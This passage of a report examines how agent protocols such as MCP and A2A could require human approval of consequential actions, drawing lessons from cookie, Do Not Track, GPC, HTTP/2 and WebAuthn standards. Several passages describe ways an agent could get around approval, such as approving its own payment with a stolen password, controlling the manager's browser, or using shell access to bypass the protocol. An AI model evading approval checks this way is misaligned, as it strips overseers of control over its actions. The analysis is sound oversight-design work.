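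Making actions reversible requires the most support from the protocol. Anthropic lets Claude edit project files without review partly because developers can inspect the changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Outside tools often have no equivalent. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a 1,500-euro travel budget that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

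Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways such workflows can go wrong, and find that MCP's annotations can't fully express what an agent needs to know to prevent any of them. For example, the annotations have no field for whether a payment is reversible or how to check that it went through. If the connection fails during a call to `pay_invoice`, requesting a refund might recover money the company never paid. Cancelling a task under MCP's Tasks extension doesn't undo what the server has already done.

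Reversing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. If the supplier ships the goods as soon as the payment arrives, a refund an hour later won't bring them back, so the check has to come before the payment.

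## What happened when earlier internet standards built in user consent?

Designers of web standards tried to protect users' choices long before AI agents appeared, but they relied on browser makers, websites and advertisers to put their rules into effect. The main browsers ignored a rule that restricted tracking by cookies, yet they required encryption that a later standard had left optional. Most companies disregarded a "do not track" signal. In recent tests, almost half of the websites recorded a similar signal that is backed by law. Passkey logins carry signed evidence that a person was present, and any website can require it.

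### Cookies and a default that browsers ignored

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and gets back on the next visit. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket. But a page can also load an advertisement from another company's server, and that company can set its own cookie. If its ads appear on thousands of sites, it can follow the same browser across them. The visitor never chose to contact this company and may not know that it exists.

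*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), an IETF standard better known as RFC 2109, calls a request "unverifiable" if the user can't review the address before the browser contacts it. When making such a request, the browser must not start or continue a cookie session with an unrelated site. Browser makers could offer a setting that lifted this restriction, "so long as these override options default to 'off'". Kristol and Montulli plainly meant the restriction as a requirement, although the IETF didn't publish its definition of a capitalised MUST until a month later.

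Netscape and Microsoft, which made the main browsers, both left third-party cookies on by default. In *HTTP Cookies* (2001), David Kristol, who co-wrote the standard, attributes this to how the companies made money. They gave their browsers away and sold server software, and the customers who bought it wanted targeted advertising, which was easiest with third-party cookies. Netscape added a setting to block them, but few people change a default. Kristol cites a count in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views.

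Kristol also blames delay. Netscape's browser had supported cookies since September 1994, and the IETF group began work on its standard in December 1995. The group nearly finished the text in seven months, but publication took another seven. In those 14 months, Microsoft became a serious competitor and advertising networks grew from almost nothing into a business that depended on third-party cookies. An earlier rule might have met less resistance. But the IETF had no power to enforce it, so browser makers could have changed the default as soon as their customers asked.

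The group had little evidence of harm. When people asked Kristol for actual privacy violations, he answered that the threat was hypothetical. In January 2000, news broke that the advertising company DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge, which led to a federal investigation. The IETF kept the cookie rule in a revised standard that October, but the main browser makers largely ignored the revision too. Apple's Safari began to block all third-party cookies by default in 2020. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, so it had less to lose than a company that depended on targeted advertising.

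### Encryption that browsers required and the standard didn't

HTTP is the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange pages. In 2015 the IETF published a faster version, HTTP/2, after a long argument over whether to require encryption with TLS, the technology behind "https" addresses. Encryption protects users without requiring a decision from them, so the argument was about built-in protection, not consent.

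Nottingham, who chaired the working group, recalls strong support for requiring encryption and vocal objections that the IETF shouldn't impose it on every use of HTTP. The group reached no consensus, so the specification allows both encrypted and unencrypted connections. The MUST in the passage Ahn quotes requires connections that use TLS to use version 1.2 or higher.

The browser makers went further. The developer Daniel Stenberg reported on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2015), that the Firefox and Chrome teams intended to support HTTP/2 only over TLS, which made encryption "mandatory in effect". Entrust (2015) noted that Apple had announced the same condition for its 2015 operating systems. Internet Explorer's developers had planned to support unencrypted connections too, but a later post on Stenberg's blog refers to all browsers supporting HTTP/2 only over encrypted ones.

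Stenberg's guide, http2 explained, gives two reasons why browser makers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. The first was respect for users' privacy. The second was that equipment between a browser and a website often assumes unencrypted web traffic follows the old protocol and can corrupt traffic that doesn't, so encrypted connections got through more often. By requiring encryption, browser makers could therefore protect users and also make their own products more reliable.

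A website that doesn't encrypt still works, but the browser falls back to the older protocol and pages may load more slowly. The browser applies this condition at every connection, so no one has to inspect the site. Outside help also lowered the cost of complying. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) mentions Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free encryption certificates.

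In March 2016 a developer complained to the working group about the "de facto requirement" to use TLS, and Nottingham (2016) replied that the group had decided not to require it. The standard left encryption optional, but websites had to encrypt to serve HTTP/2 to visitors using the main browsers.

### Do Not Track, a request that sites could ignore

With Do Not Track (DNT), a browser adds one line, `DNT: 1`, to each request it sends to a website. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, set up a working group for it in 2011. Firefox and Internet Explorer began supporting the signal that year, and Safari and Chrome did so in 2012, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

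W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) defines a way to express "a user's preference regarding tracking", but W3C never completed a binding standard for how websites had to respond. The group couldn't agree on what "tracking" meant. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, cited this failure, among others, when it left the group in September 2013.

The members also fought over defaults. Microsoft switched the signal on in the express setup of Windows 8 and Internet Explorer 10. Yahoo and Google argued that websites shouldn't have to honour a signal the user hadn't chosen, as AdExchanger reported at the time. But sites couldn't reliably tell who had turned the signal on, because `DNT: 1` looks the same whether it was the user or Microsoft. W3C's draft allowed browsers to send the signal only if the user had deliberately chosen to, according to The National Law Review's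 *Web Standards Group Releases Candidate Recommendation*.

Hils and colleagues cite Mozilla's figure that 17% of Firefox users in the United States had turned on Do Not Track. Yet only nine companies publicly said they supported it.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Tools for Limiting Behavioral Advertising*, by Balebako, Leon and colleagues, describes a November 2011 test of whether the DNT signal limited ad targeting. Automated browsers visited websites about a topic such as weddings or European travel, then opened general news sites, where the researchers compared Google's text ads with those shown to browsers with other settings. Tools that blocked advertisers' domains limited the targeting, as did the advertising industry's own opt-out cookies, but the DNT signal did not. The test covered only Google's text ads in the year that Firefox introduced DNT, so it can't show how every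 advertiser behaved later.

The working group decided in October 2018 to close. In an exchange over its final statement, Fielding (2018), one of DNT's editors, wrote that more than enough ordinary sites had implemented DNT. Matthias Schunter, a co-chair, thought the main bottleneck was third parties such as advertising companies. These companies would also lose the most by obeying DNT requests.

### Global Privacy Control, a similar signal with a law behind it

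Global Privacy Control (GPC) works nearly the same way. The browser adds `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests to ask websites not to sell the user's personal data or share it with third parties. The technical text is no stricter than DNT's. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) allows websites to interpret the signal "as they find most appropriate" if no law or other requirement applies.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, and businesses covered by the act have had to treat GPC as an opt-out request since January 2021 (PPC Land). This duty took effect before the standard was finished. GPC was still a working draft when W3C published a new version in April 2026 (W3C, 2026). California fined the cosmetics retailer Sephora $1.2 million for ignoring the signal, and Disney later paid $2.75 million under the same act, according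 to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

Researchers can partly measure compliance because many websites record a visitor's opt-out in a standard format that other companies' software can read. They can turn on GPC in a test browser, visit one of these sites and check whether the record changes.

| Signal | Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
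|---|---|---|---|
| DNT | Hils and colleagues | Companies that publicly supported it | 9 |
| DNT | Balebako and colleagues | Whether it limited targeting in Google's text ads, 2011 | No |
| GPC | Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* | Sites that changed every opt-out record they kept, April 2024 | 45% |
| GPC | Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All* | Sites that changed the record, August 2025 | 47% in each of two formats |

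The DNT and GPC figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between nine companies for DNT and almost half of the tested sites for GPC is large. The GPC percentages also cover only sites that keep such a record. Hausladen and colleagues found that only about a third of the sites with signs of selling or sharing data kept one.

Recording an opt-out doesn't necessarily stop the tracking. Aziz and Wilson tried several ways of opting out, including GPC, and looked for tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit. Between 57% and 64% of the sites loaded fewer pixels afterwards, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because a website is still allowed to pass data to a company that works for it under a restrictive contract. Researchers can't check this because they can't see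 those contracts.

The user's choice also often failed to reach advertisers. In ordinary browsing, 82.7% of the advertising companies never received a consent record in either format. The researchers then inserted a correct opt-out record into every page they visited. Of the 20 busiest advertisers that ever received such records, half still got the opt-out in fewer than 10% of requests.

Enforcement seems to matter. Websites can publish a small file to declare that they support GPC. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) followed a sample of sites in which the number with this file rose from 18 to 56 until enforcement of California's amended privacy law began, and then levelled off. In W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), a request for technical review, GPC's editors reported over 385,000 declarations across the web by August 2026. They also noted that Amazon had received about 349.5 million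 opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on. However, publishing a declaration takes little effort and doesn't prove that a website honors GPC requests.

The law is growing stricter. Since January 2026, California has required websites to confirm to users that they honoured the signal, though *GPC Opt Out* (Grigsby, 2026) found that many consent banners do so in a very confusing way. Another California law will require every browser to offer a GPC setting from January 2027. W3C's reviewers approved of GPC overall but worried that its close link to American law might limit its adoption elsewhere.

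### How a website can check that a person is present

WebAuthn, short for Web Authentication, is the W3C standard behind passkeys. A phone, computer or small USB key acts as the "authenticator" and holds a separate secret key for each website. When a user logs in to a bank, the bank's request could contain these lines:

```json
{
  "challenge": "random-value-from-the-bank",
  "rpId": "bank.example",
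  "userVerification": "required"
}
```

The browser passes the request to the authenticator, which asks the person to respond. The authenticator then signs a reply that covers the random challenge, the website's identity and several yes-or-no flags. Because the challenge is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old reply. Two of the flags concern the person:

| Flag | What the authenticator checks | What the flag leaves open |
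|---|---|---|
| User present | Someone touched the device or made a similar gesture | Who it was |
| User verified | Someone entered the right PIN or passed a fingerprint or face check | Which of the people who can unlock the device it was |

The presence flag stops a remote attacker who has taken over a computer from silently using the USB key plugged into it, because someone has to touch the key. A colleague at the next desk could still touch it. Verification makes that harder, but a relative whose finger is also registered on the phone would pass, because the authenticator checks the fingerprint itself and never sends it to the bank.

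The standard requires websites to check the presence flag at every ordinary login but lets them choose whether to require user verification. If a website sets verification to "required", the login fails when the authenticator can't verify the user. The default setting, "preferred", lets the login continue without verification. A bank that insists on verification must also check for the verification flag in the signed reply, because malicious software in the browser could change "required" to "discouraged" before the request reaches the authenticator. The reply could then have a valid signature but lack the flag.

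The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them, and a program that imitates an authenticator can set both without asking the user. A website can request attestation, a signed statement about the make of the device, and accept only makes it trusts. But many passkeys that users synchronise between devices come without attestation, so a website that required it would turn away some customers.

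Neither flag records what the person meant to approve. WebAuthn's first version, from 2019, had an optional extension for this, which let a website have the authenticator display and sign a short text, such as payment details. The main browsers didn't implement it, and W3C's working group removed it from the 2021 version. Payment rules have had to link the person to the transaction separately.

The login flags fared better because the companies involved had reasons to support them. A few makers of browsers, operating systems and security keys did most of the technical work, and they wanted to sell safer products. Websites also suffer when criminals take over their customers' accounts. A website can still leave verification out, but its users then get weaker protection.

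### What separated success from failure

| Case | Who had to act | Did they gain by complying? | Could others check? | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | Two main browser makers | No | Yes, the default was visible | None | Both ignored the rule |
| Encryption in HTTP/2 | A few browser makers, then websites | Yes | Yes, at every connection | None needed | Browsers required it anyway |
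| Do Not Track | Thousands of sites and advertisers | No | Hardly | None | Most ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Thousands of sites and advertisers | Only by avoiding penalties | In part | California and other states | Almost half of tested sites recorded it |
| WebAuthn flags | A few device and browser makers, then websites | Yes | Yes, through the signature | None needed | Websites can enforce them |

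A protection can spread quickly when it has few implementers, but they may choose not to adopt it. A handful of browser teams could make encryption a condition for HTTP/2 across the web. The cookie rule could be defeated by just two browser makers leaving a setting unchanged. Privacy signals have thousands of implementers, so one company's refusal matters less, but a regulator has many more companies to watch.

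Companies' incentives match the outcomes most closely. Companies followed the standard, or went beyond it, when that served their interests, and resisted it when it threatened their income. Google did both. Its Chrome team insisted on encryption, while the company argued that websites could disregard DNT signals that were on by default. This explanation is hard to disprove, because observers often infer a company's incentives from what it did. Kristol also wrote his account as a participant whose rule had lost.

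Being able to check compliance wasn't enough by itself. Anyone could open a browser in 1997 and see that it accepted third-party cookies, but nobody could make its maker change the setting. In HTTP/2 and WebAuthn, the program that checks compliance can also refuse to proceed if the check fails. The browser won't use the new protocol, or the bank won't let the user in. DNT allowed neither checking nor refusal. A user could send the signal but couldn't see what an advertiser did with the data, and Hils and colleagues conclude that there is "no way of auditing" this. Compliance with GPC can be partly checked, because researchers can read the opt-out records but not the private contracts.

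Legal backing made the most difference where companies had little reason of their own to act. Encryption and WebAuthn's flags didn't need it, because companies already had reasons to adopt them. DNT and GPC come closest to a fair comparison, since both send one line to many of the same websites and advertisers. When a W3C reviewer asked in October 2026 how they differed, another answered that GPC has a law directly attached to it. But the law also defined what the signal means, and "do not sell or share" is a narrower request than "do not track". Some of GPC's success may come from that clearer definition rather than the threat of fines. Even so, more than half of the tested sites failed to record the GPC signal, which suggests that a law with few penalties changes what only some companies do.

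### How five chosen cases can mislead

These cases are well known because of how they ended, so anyone choosing them already knows the results. They exclude proposals that no company ever tried, so they can't show how often such rules succeed. With four factors and so few outcomes, several explanations would fit equally well. The cases also differ in what users must do. Encryption requires no decision from the user, a privacy signal requires one decision for all websites, and WebAuthn requires a gesture at each login. The success of encryption is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule that interrupts people would succeed.

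Other standards fit this pattern less neatly. Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C recommended in 2002, websites described their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read and compare with the user's wishes. The browser did this automatically, as in HTTP/2, but it checked only the website's own description. Microsoft's browser accepted cookies from sites whose P3P description contained certain errors, and many sites exploited this. Researchers found that 2,756 websites had copied a faulty example from a Microsoft support page, including its typing error.

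The advertising industry's Transparency and Consent Framework, by contrast, was widely adopted. It records users' answers to the consent banners on European websites, and 684 advertising companies had joined by February 2021. Hils and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because a recorded "yes" helps a company justify its use of personal data under European law. Wide adoption didn't ensure that users' choices were followed. Earlier studies found that some banners recorded consent the user hadn't given, and a click on "Reject all" didn't always cover every use of the data. Hils and colleagues estimate that people had spent at least 2,500 years answering the banners of a single provider.

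## How could stronger approval rules enter the protocols, and what stands in the way?

Engineers have drafted several ways to strengthen human approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a formal route for optional additions, A2A lets companies add their own data and task states, and two groups have published designs for signed approvals. But as of 28 November 2026, MCP's list of accepted and final proposals included none that required approval for tool calls or changed the risk labels on tools.

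### A gap analysis from June 2026

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five protocols: MCP, A2A, IBM's ACP, ANP and ERC-8004. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum proposal for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain. They scored each protocol on six dimensions, giving two points for full support, one for partial support and none if the specification had nothing relevant.

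| Dimension | What the protocol would have to define | Best score among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who joins a group of agents, who can remove them and what roles they have | 1 |
| Deliberation | How agents present and challenge arguments | 1 |
| Voting | How agents combine their views into a decision | 0 |
| Dissent | How the record keeps minority views | 0 |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | 0 |
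| Audit | A tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision | 1 |

Out of a possible 12 points, ACP and ERC-8004 scored two, MCP and A2A scored one, and ANP scored none.

The zeros for human escalation depend on a narrow definition. Kang and Diponegoro focus on groups of agents that make decisions together. In their example, five agents judge whether a system's design meets compliance rules, and the decision goes to a vice president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. A manager approving a payment is a different case, so they exclude MCP's elicitation feature as "user-input solicitation, not governance escalation".

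MCP's elicitation feature arguably deserves a point even under Kang and Diponegoro's own rules, which define escalation as both the conditions and the mechanism for sending a decision to a person. Elicitation provides the mechanism without the conditions, which fits their description of partial support. A2A arguably deserves a point too, because agents can use its AUTH_REQUIRED state, which Kang and Diponegoro don't discuss, to pass an approval request up a chain to a person. With these changes, MCP and A2A would each score two, but neither protocol specifies when a person has to decide.

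The analysis also contains factual errors. It treats ACP as a separate protocol ten months after ACP merged into A2A, and dates A2A's donation to the Linux Foundation to 2026 instead of June 2025. It lists sampling among MCP's later additions, although the first specification included it.

Kang and Diponegoro estimate that the gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months, mainly through A2A extensions. They base this on the pace of recent changes, which is weak evidence for a forecast. For example, ERC-8004 added reputation records about six months after researchers pointed out that they were missing. They also note that nobody had proposed a governance extension in A2A's first "6+ months", but A2A had been public for 14 months when they wrote, which suggests slower progress.

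Their window runs from December 2026 to June 2027. MCP's March 2027 revision falls inside it, but a new approval rule that misses the mid-January freeze would have to wait for the next revision. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap lists that revision for September, after the window closes. Extensions could arrive sooner because they aren't tied to revisions.

### Six possible changes

| Change | Who has to agree | Who has to build it | Position in late 2026 |
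|---|---|---|---|
| Turn SHOULD into MUST | MCP's core maintainers | Makers of host applications | No accepted proposal |
| Approval extension for MCP | The companies that use it, and the core maintainers if it is to be official | Makers of hosts and servers | No official extension |
| Signed receipts | The service that acts and its customers | Banks, other services and makers of approval software | Two individual drafts, one of them expired |
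| Vetted risk labels | The core maintainers and a reviewer that hosts trust | Makers of servers and hosts, and the reviewer | Drafts for new labels |
| A2A extension for permissions | The companies that use it, and A2A's steering committee if it is to be official | Makers of agents and identity services | A proposal and an experiment |
| Conformance tests | MCP's maintainers | Test writers and application makers | Mandatory for new core features |

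### Turning SHOULD into MUST

MCP's maintainers have already made one consent rule mandatory. Some applications let users install a local MCP server with one click, and an attacker could hide a harmful command in the installation link. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that is now final, requires these applications to show the exact command in full, warn the user, and stop unless the user agrees.

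The precedent shows that the maintainers will write rules for what happens on a user's screen, even though no server can check compliance. But this case was easy because Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two popular code editors, already had consent dialogs, and a user who has just clicked "install" is there to answer. Tool calls are far more frequent, and agents often make them when nobody is watching. Most of the applications that Yao and colleagues examined had no approval step for tool calls by default.

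A narrower rule would have a better chance of being adopted. It could require approval only for actions such as payments and deletions, and let an administrator approve some of them in advance. The bookkeeping application would then have to show the manager the 4,800-euro payment unless a standing company rule covered it. If the model had misread the amount, the manager could catch the error by reading the prompt.

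An administrator could also use the exception for standing rules to write a rule that allows everything, which would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. The maintainers would have to define which actions count as serious, which raises the problem of unreliable labels again.

### An approval extension

An extension would let a few companies start without persuading everyone else. A client declares the extensions it supports in every request, so a payment service could look for a line like this, with an invented name:

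```json
"extensions": {
  "com.example/payment-approval": { "revision": "1" }
}
```

The extension could require the client to attach a record of who approved the payment, when, and for what amount. If a client didn't support the extension, the server could refuse to pay. The bookkeeping agent would get an error, and the company would discover before any money moved that its application had no approval step.

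Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, any company can publish an extension under its own domain name. To become official, it has to pass through several stages:

1. An experimental extension needs the backing of a working group or interest group, and its developers can change it at any time.
2. To reach the beta stage, it needs a proposal, working code in an official SDK, and the core maintainers' approval.
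3. To become stable, it needs a client and a server that different teams have built and that work together, plus a conformance test. Alternatively, the maintainers can move it from beta into the core protocol.

The maintainers' official extensions cover authorisation, interactive interfaces, long-running tasks, agent skills, server discovery and events. None of them provides a general approval step for tool calls.

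An extension stays off until a developer turns it on, and SDK makers don't have to support it. If only one small payment provider requires it, application makers may ignore that provider, much as they ignored sampling. Without a signature, a dishonest client could fake the approval record.

### Signed receipts for one exact action

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, proposed moving the confirmation out of the agent's reach. For the invoice, it would work like this:

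1. The agent asks the bank to pay. The bank recognises the caller as an agent and finds that its policy requires a person's confirmation.
2. The bank replies that it has received the request but not carried it out. It includes a link to a confirmation service, a link to the payment details, and a link where the agent can later find the result.
3. The manager logs in to the confirmation service, which fetches the details from the bank. The bank has signed them, so the agent can't alter them.
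4. The manager approves. The service adds its own signature and returns the record to the bank.
5. The bank makes the payment, and the agent collects the result.

The bank can run the confirmation service itself or leave it to an independent organisation that the user trusts. MCP's URL mode, which arrived four months after the first CHEQ draft, already lets a manager approve a payment on the bank's own page. CHEQ would add a signed record that other organisations could check.

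CHEQ's design has two weak points. The bank has to notice that the caller is an agent, which is hard if the agent controls the manager's browser. CHEQ also accepts a successful login without checking that a human is present, so an agent with the manager's password could approve its own payment.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, addresses the second weakness by having the approver sign with a key on their own device. Before signing, the device checks the person's fingerprint, face or PIN, as it does for a passkey login. The signature covers a fingerprint of the exact action, whose details could look like this in simplified form:

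```json
{
  "action_type": "invoice.pay",
  "parameters": {
    "amount": "4800.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "beneficiary_account_hash": "sha256:..."
  },
  "initiator": "bookkeeping-agent",
  "policy_id": "payments-over-1000@v3"
}
```

Each approval expires and works only once, and the agent that proposed the action can't approve it. A company can require two approvers for large sums. Unlike AP2's payee field, the record can also hold the destination account, in scrambled form. The bank would detect any change to the account after the manager approved the payment. But if a forged account was on the invoice from the start, the manager could still approve it by mistake.

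The receipt protects the payment only if someone checks it. Schrock therefore distinguishes three kinds of deployment. In the strongest, the bank verifies the approval before it pays. In the second, a gateway between the agent and the bank verifies the approval, but whoever controls the gateway's code can bypass the check. In the weakest, the company only keeps receipts for later audits, and nothing stops an unapproved payment.

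Schrock calls a misleading display the gravest risk, because a manager could sign for one action while the screen shows another. For high-value actions, the draft requires a second display that the approval software's operator doesn't control, such as a message from the bank to the manager's phone. Another risk is the directory that lists each person's key, because an operator that controls it could add its own key under the manager's name.

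Neither design is close to becoming a standard. Rosenberg and colleagues last revised CHEQ in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026. Schrock's draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the design. According to the July version, the design's reference software still lacked three of the required mechanisms. Another company had announced an independent implementation but had not finished it.

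### Risk labels that someone has checked

In February 2025, a developer with the username bilby91 (2025) proposed a "sensitive" flag for tools that need the user's explicit confirmation. A month later, the maintainers instead introduced annotations, which describe a tool but leave the decision about confirmation to the client. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group on annotations still lists several drafts for new labels. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them after running MCP in production. It would add labels for how sensitive data is and how far to trust it. Another draft would let a client request information about a planned call before making it. A file tool that can both read and delete could then count as risky only when the planned call would delete something.

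Adding more labels doesn't solve the trust problem, because the server still supplies them. A vetted label would need a reviewer, such as a registry or a host maker, to examine `pay_invoice` and sign a statement that it moves money. A host that trusted the reviewer would then ask the manager for approval even if the server had labeled the tool read-only.

Reviewing servers would take continuing work, because a server's code can change the day after a review. A reviewer can't see a remote server's code unless the operator shares it, and can't guarantee that the operator runs the version it shared. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations distinguishes hints, which still help when some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which have to be true. It recommends enforcing contracts through permissions or the software that runs the tool.

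### Limiting and withdrawing permissions in A2A

AGNTCY's proposed permission would limit what the bank's agent may do with the manager's approval, but A2A would still need a standard way to withdraw that permission. An extension could require the bank to check, just before paying, that the permission was still valid. A manager who discovered a forged invoice an hour after approving it could then stop the payment if it hadn't yet gone out.

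The bank, the payment provider and the issuer of the permission would all have to support the check. If the issuer's service was down, the bank would have to hold legitimate payments or risk paying on a cancelled permission. Signed receipts have the same problem. As Schrock notes, a receipt checked offline shows that the approval was valid when it was given, but not whether someone has since withdrawn the approver's key.

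Engineers are also trying to strengthen approval through OAuth. IETF slides from July 2025 describe a long-running agent that asks for an extra permission when it needs one and waits while the authorisation service contacts a person. The permissions would need plain-language descriptions so that the model could choose the right one. The model might still choose too broad a permission, and the person might grant it.

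### Conformance tests

Since 2026, a change to MCP's core can't become final until the official test suite includes a matching test, according to the protocol's release candidate announcement. A new approval rule would therefore need a test. Delimarsky's consent rule predates this requirement and listed no reference implementation.

Such a test could offer an application a fake payment tool, have the model request a payment, and simulate a user who never clicks "approve". If the tool receives the call anyway, the application fails the test. A company choosing bookkeeping software could compare the products' results before giving one access to its bank account.

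The maintainers currently use the suite to rate official SDKs, but the application built on an SDK, not the SDK itself, displays the approval prompt. Application makers would therefore have to agree to the test, or large customers would have to demand it. A product could also pass with approval switched on and ship with it switched off, so the test should use the default settings. No automated test can show whether real users read the prompt.

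### Does approval belong in the application?

According to the minutes of the IETF meeting in Vienna, Mark Nottingham asked why building context management into a protocol was better than handling it at the endpoints. Richard Barnes suggested that the problem looked like one for applications. They were discussing sessions, but the same objection applies to approval, because the application has the user's identity and request and controls the screen.

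This objection is largely right when one company runs the whole process, because the company can choose an application that asks before paying or put its own gateway in front of the bank. But the bank can't see the application's screen, so if it wants evidence of approval from thousands of customers with different software, it needs a common format. It would be sensible to leave the design of the prompt to the application and use the protocol to carry the evidence.

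In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues make a broader case for shared systems outside the agent, which they compare to the technology that secures web connections. They propose "oversight layers", which detect when a person should step in and let them do so, and methods for undoing an agent's actions. The paper is a research agenda and does not specify message formats.

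### Would it slow useful work?

MCP's users disagree about how much approval they want. The Model Context Protocol post describes developers of autonomous agents who see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, and businesses that want richer labels. But businesses also dislike repeated questions. An extension that the maintainers declared stable in June 2026 lets a company manage access to MCP servers centrally, so that employees log in once. Paul Carleton, a core maintainer, said it was partly a response to complaints about repeated consent prompts. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it, which suggests an extension can spread when large companies want what it offers.

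A rule limited to rare, serious actions would cause much less friction. Schrock requires companies to reserve signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions. Thresholds and lists of known suppliers would cover other actions. This would reduce the number of prompts, but Yan's experiment showed that people don't necessarily pay more attention when they have fewer decisions to make.

### Agents that go around the protocol

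An agent with shell access and the bank password can pay the invoice without using MCP. A strict approval rule in MCP could make this more common if developers switched to command-line tools to avoid the approval prompts.

The best reply to the objection is to have the bank refuse every large payment that lacks a valid receipt, whether the request comes through MCP, A2A, a script or a web form. But this concedes much of the objection, because the protection then comes from the bank, while the protocol makes it easier for many applications to provide the receipt. Many other actions, such as deleting files on a laptop, have no equivalent of the bank to refuse them.

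### A formal approval can mislead

A signed approval looks convincing even if the manager clicked without reading. A company might drop other safeguards because it has the signature, or use the signature to blame the employee who signed, and the record would then protect the company more than it improved the decision.

To limit such false assurance, Schrock's draft requires software to state how strongly the receipt is enforced and forbids companies from advertising more than they have deployed. The draft also recommends measuring how long people take to sign and how often they refuse. With employees' consent, a company could occasionally show a payment that doesn't match the request and see who notices. These measures would reveal careless approval, but Schrock treats them as guidance for companies and not as part of the protocol, so a company that skipped them could still produce valid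 receipts.

### Is it too late to change the protocols?

The July 2026 revision of MCP broke compatibility with earlier versions, so basic changes were still possible. SDK and application developers had ten weeks to test the final text before its release. The revision removed sessions, which was among the changes developers had requested most, according to the Model Context Protocol release post. Many of them had to rewrite their code but got simpler servers in return. A mandatory approval step, by contrast, would create extra work for most developers and annoy their users.

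The maintainers also don't want to repeat the experience. They expect that developers who adopted the July revision can move to later ones without rewriting the basic parts of their software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal for the deprecation policy records that, at a meeting in New York, large companies that use MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

An application could also avoid a new approval requirement by still declaring an older protocol revision in its requests. The requirement would take full effect only if servers refused older revisions, and a payment server that did so would turn away customers who hadn't updated.

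Reviewers' time is also scarce. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced the current plan for the Model Context Protocol in August. Proposals in its five priority areas get faster review, while others wait longer and must meet a higher standard. Approval isn't one of these areas, but agent identity is. Under agent identity, the roadmap mentions a way for servers to distinguish applications with a person present from agents running alone, though this is only under discussion. A payment server could use this to check that the manager was at the computer, but not that the manager had agreed to pay.

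Optional additions therefore remain feasible in both protocols, while a universal requirement is unlikely without strong pressure from customers or the law.

### What European law could add

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

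Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, though for remote biometric identification two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also wouldn't normally cover the bookkeeping agent, because paying a supplier isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list includes hiring, school admissions and assessing whether a person can get credit, so the article could cover an agent that used MCP tools to assess loan applicants.

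These duties apply to the companies that build and use the systems. MCP's maintainers have no duty to change the specification, but the law could still influence them indirectly. A bank whose loan agent relies on agents at other companies needs some way to interrupt those agents and find out what they did. If many banks need this, they have a reason to support a common hook and to refuse suppliers that lack it. One individual draft submitted to the IETF cites Article 14 and argues that existing agent standards don't define what human intervention looks like in a protocol. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it doesn't carry the IETF's endorsement.

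Technical standards are a more direct route. A company that follows an approved European standard under the Act is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. If such a standard specified a format for approval records, companies would have a strong reason to use that format. A standard that only required "appropriate" means of intervention would not change the protocols.

The pressure will come later than planned because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for uses such as hiring and credit, which were due to begin in August 2026, will now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will begin on 2 August 2028.

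The delay removes an immediate reason to add approval hooks to the March 2027 revision of MCP. It also leaves time to add them to the September revision, the last one planned before the December deadline. Planning for that revision begins in late January 2027, and its feature freeze would fall around mid-July.

### What an outside contributor or small funder could do

Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, an outside contributor can ask a working group's leaders to submit a proposal that names the contributor as its author. The proposal needs a working group or the core maintainers as its sponsor, so it makes sense to look for one before writing a long text. The protocol's interest group on annotations wants real examples from people who build servers and applications, and its recommendations could help a proposal find a sponsor.

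Working software would probably achieve more than another draft. CHEQ expired even though Rosenberg and Jennings, who wrote it, are experienced protocol designers and helped organise the IETF's agent effort. At the Vienna meeting, far more people volunteered to write documents than to build software. A small grant could pay two developers to build an approval extension, one in an open-source accounting application and the other in a payment server. This would produce the two independent implementations that an official extension needs to become stable.

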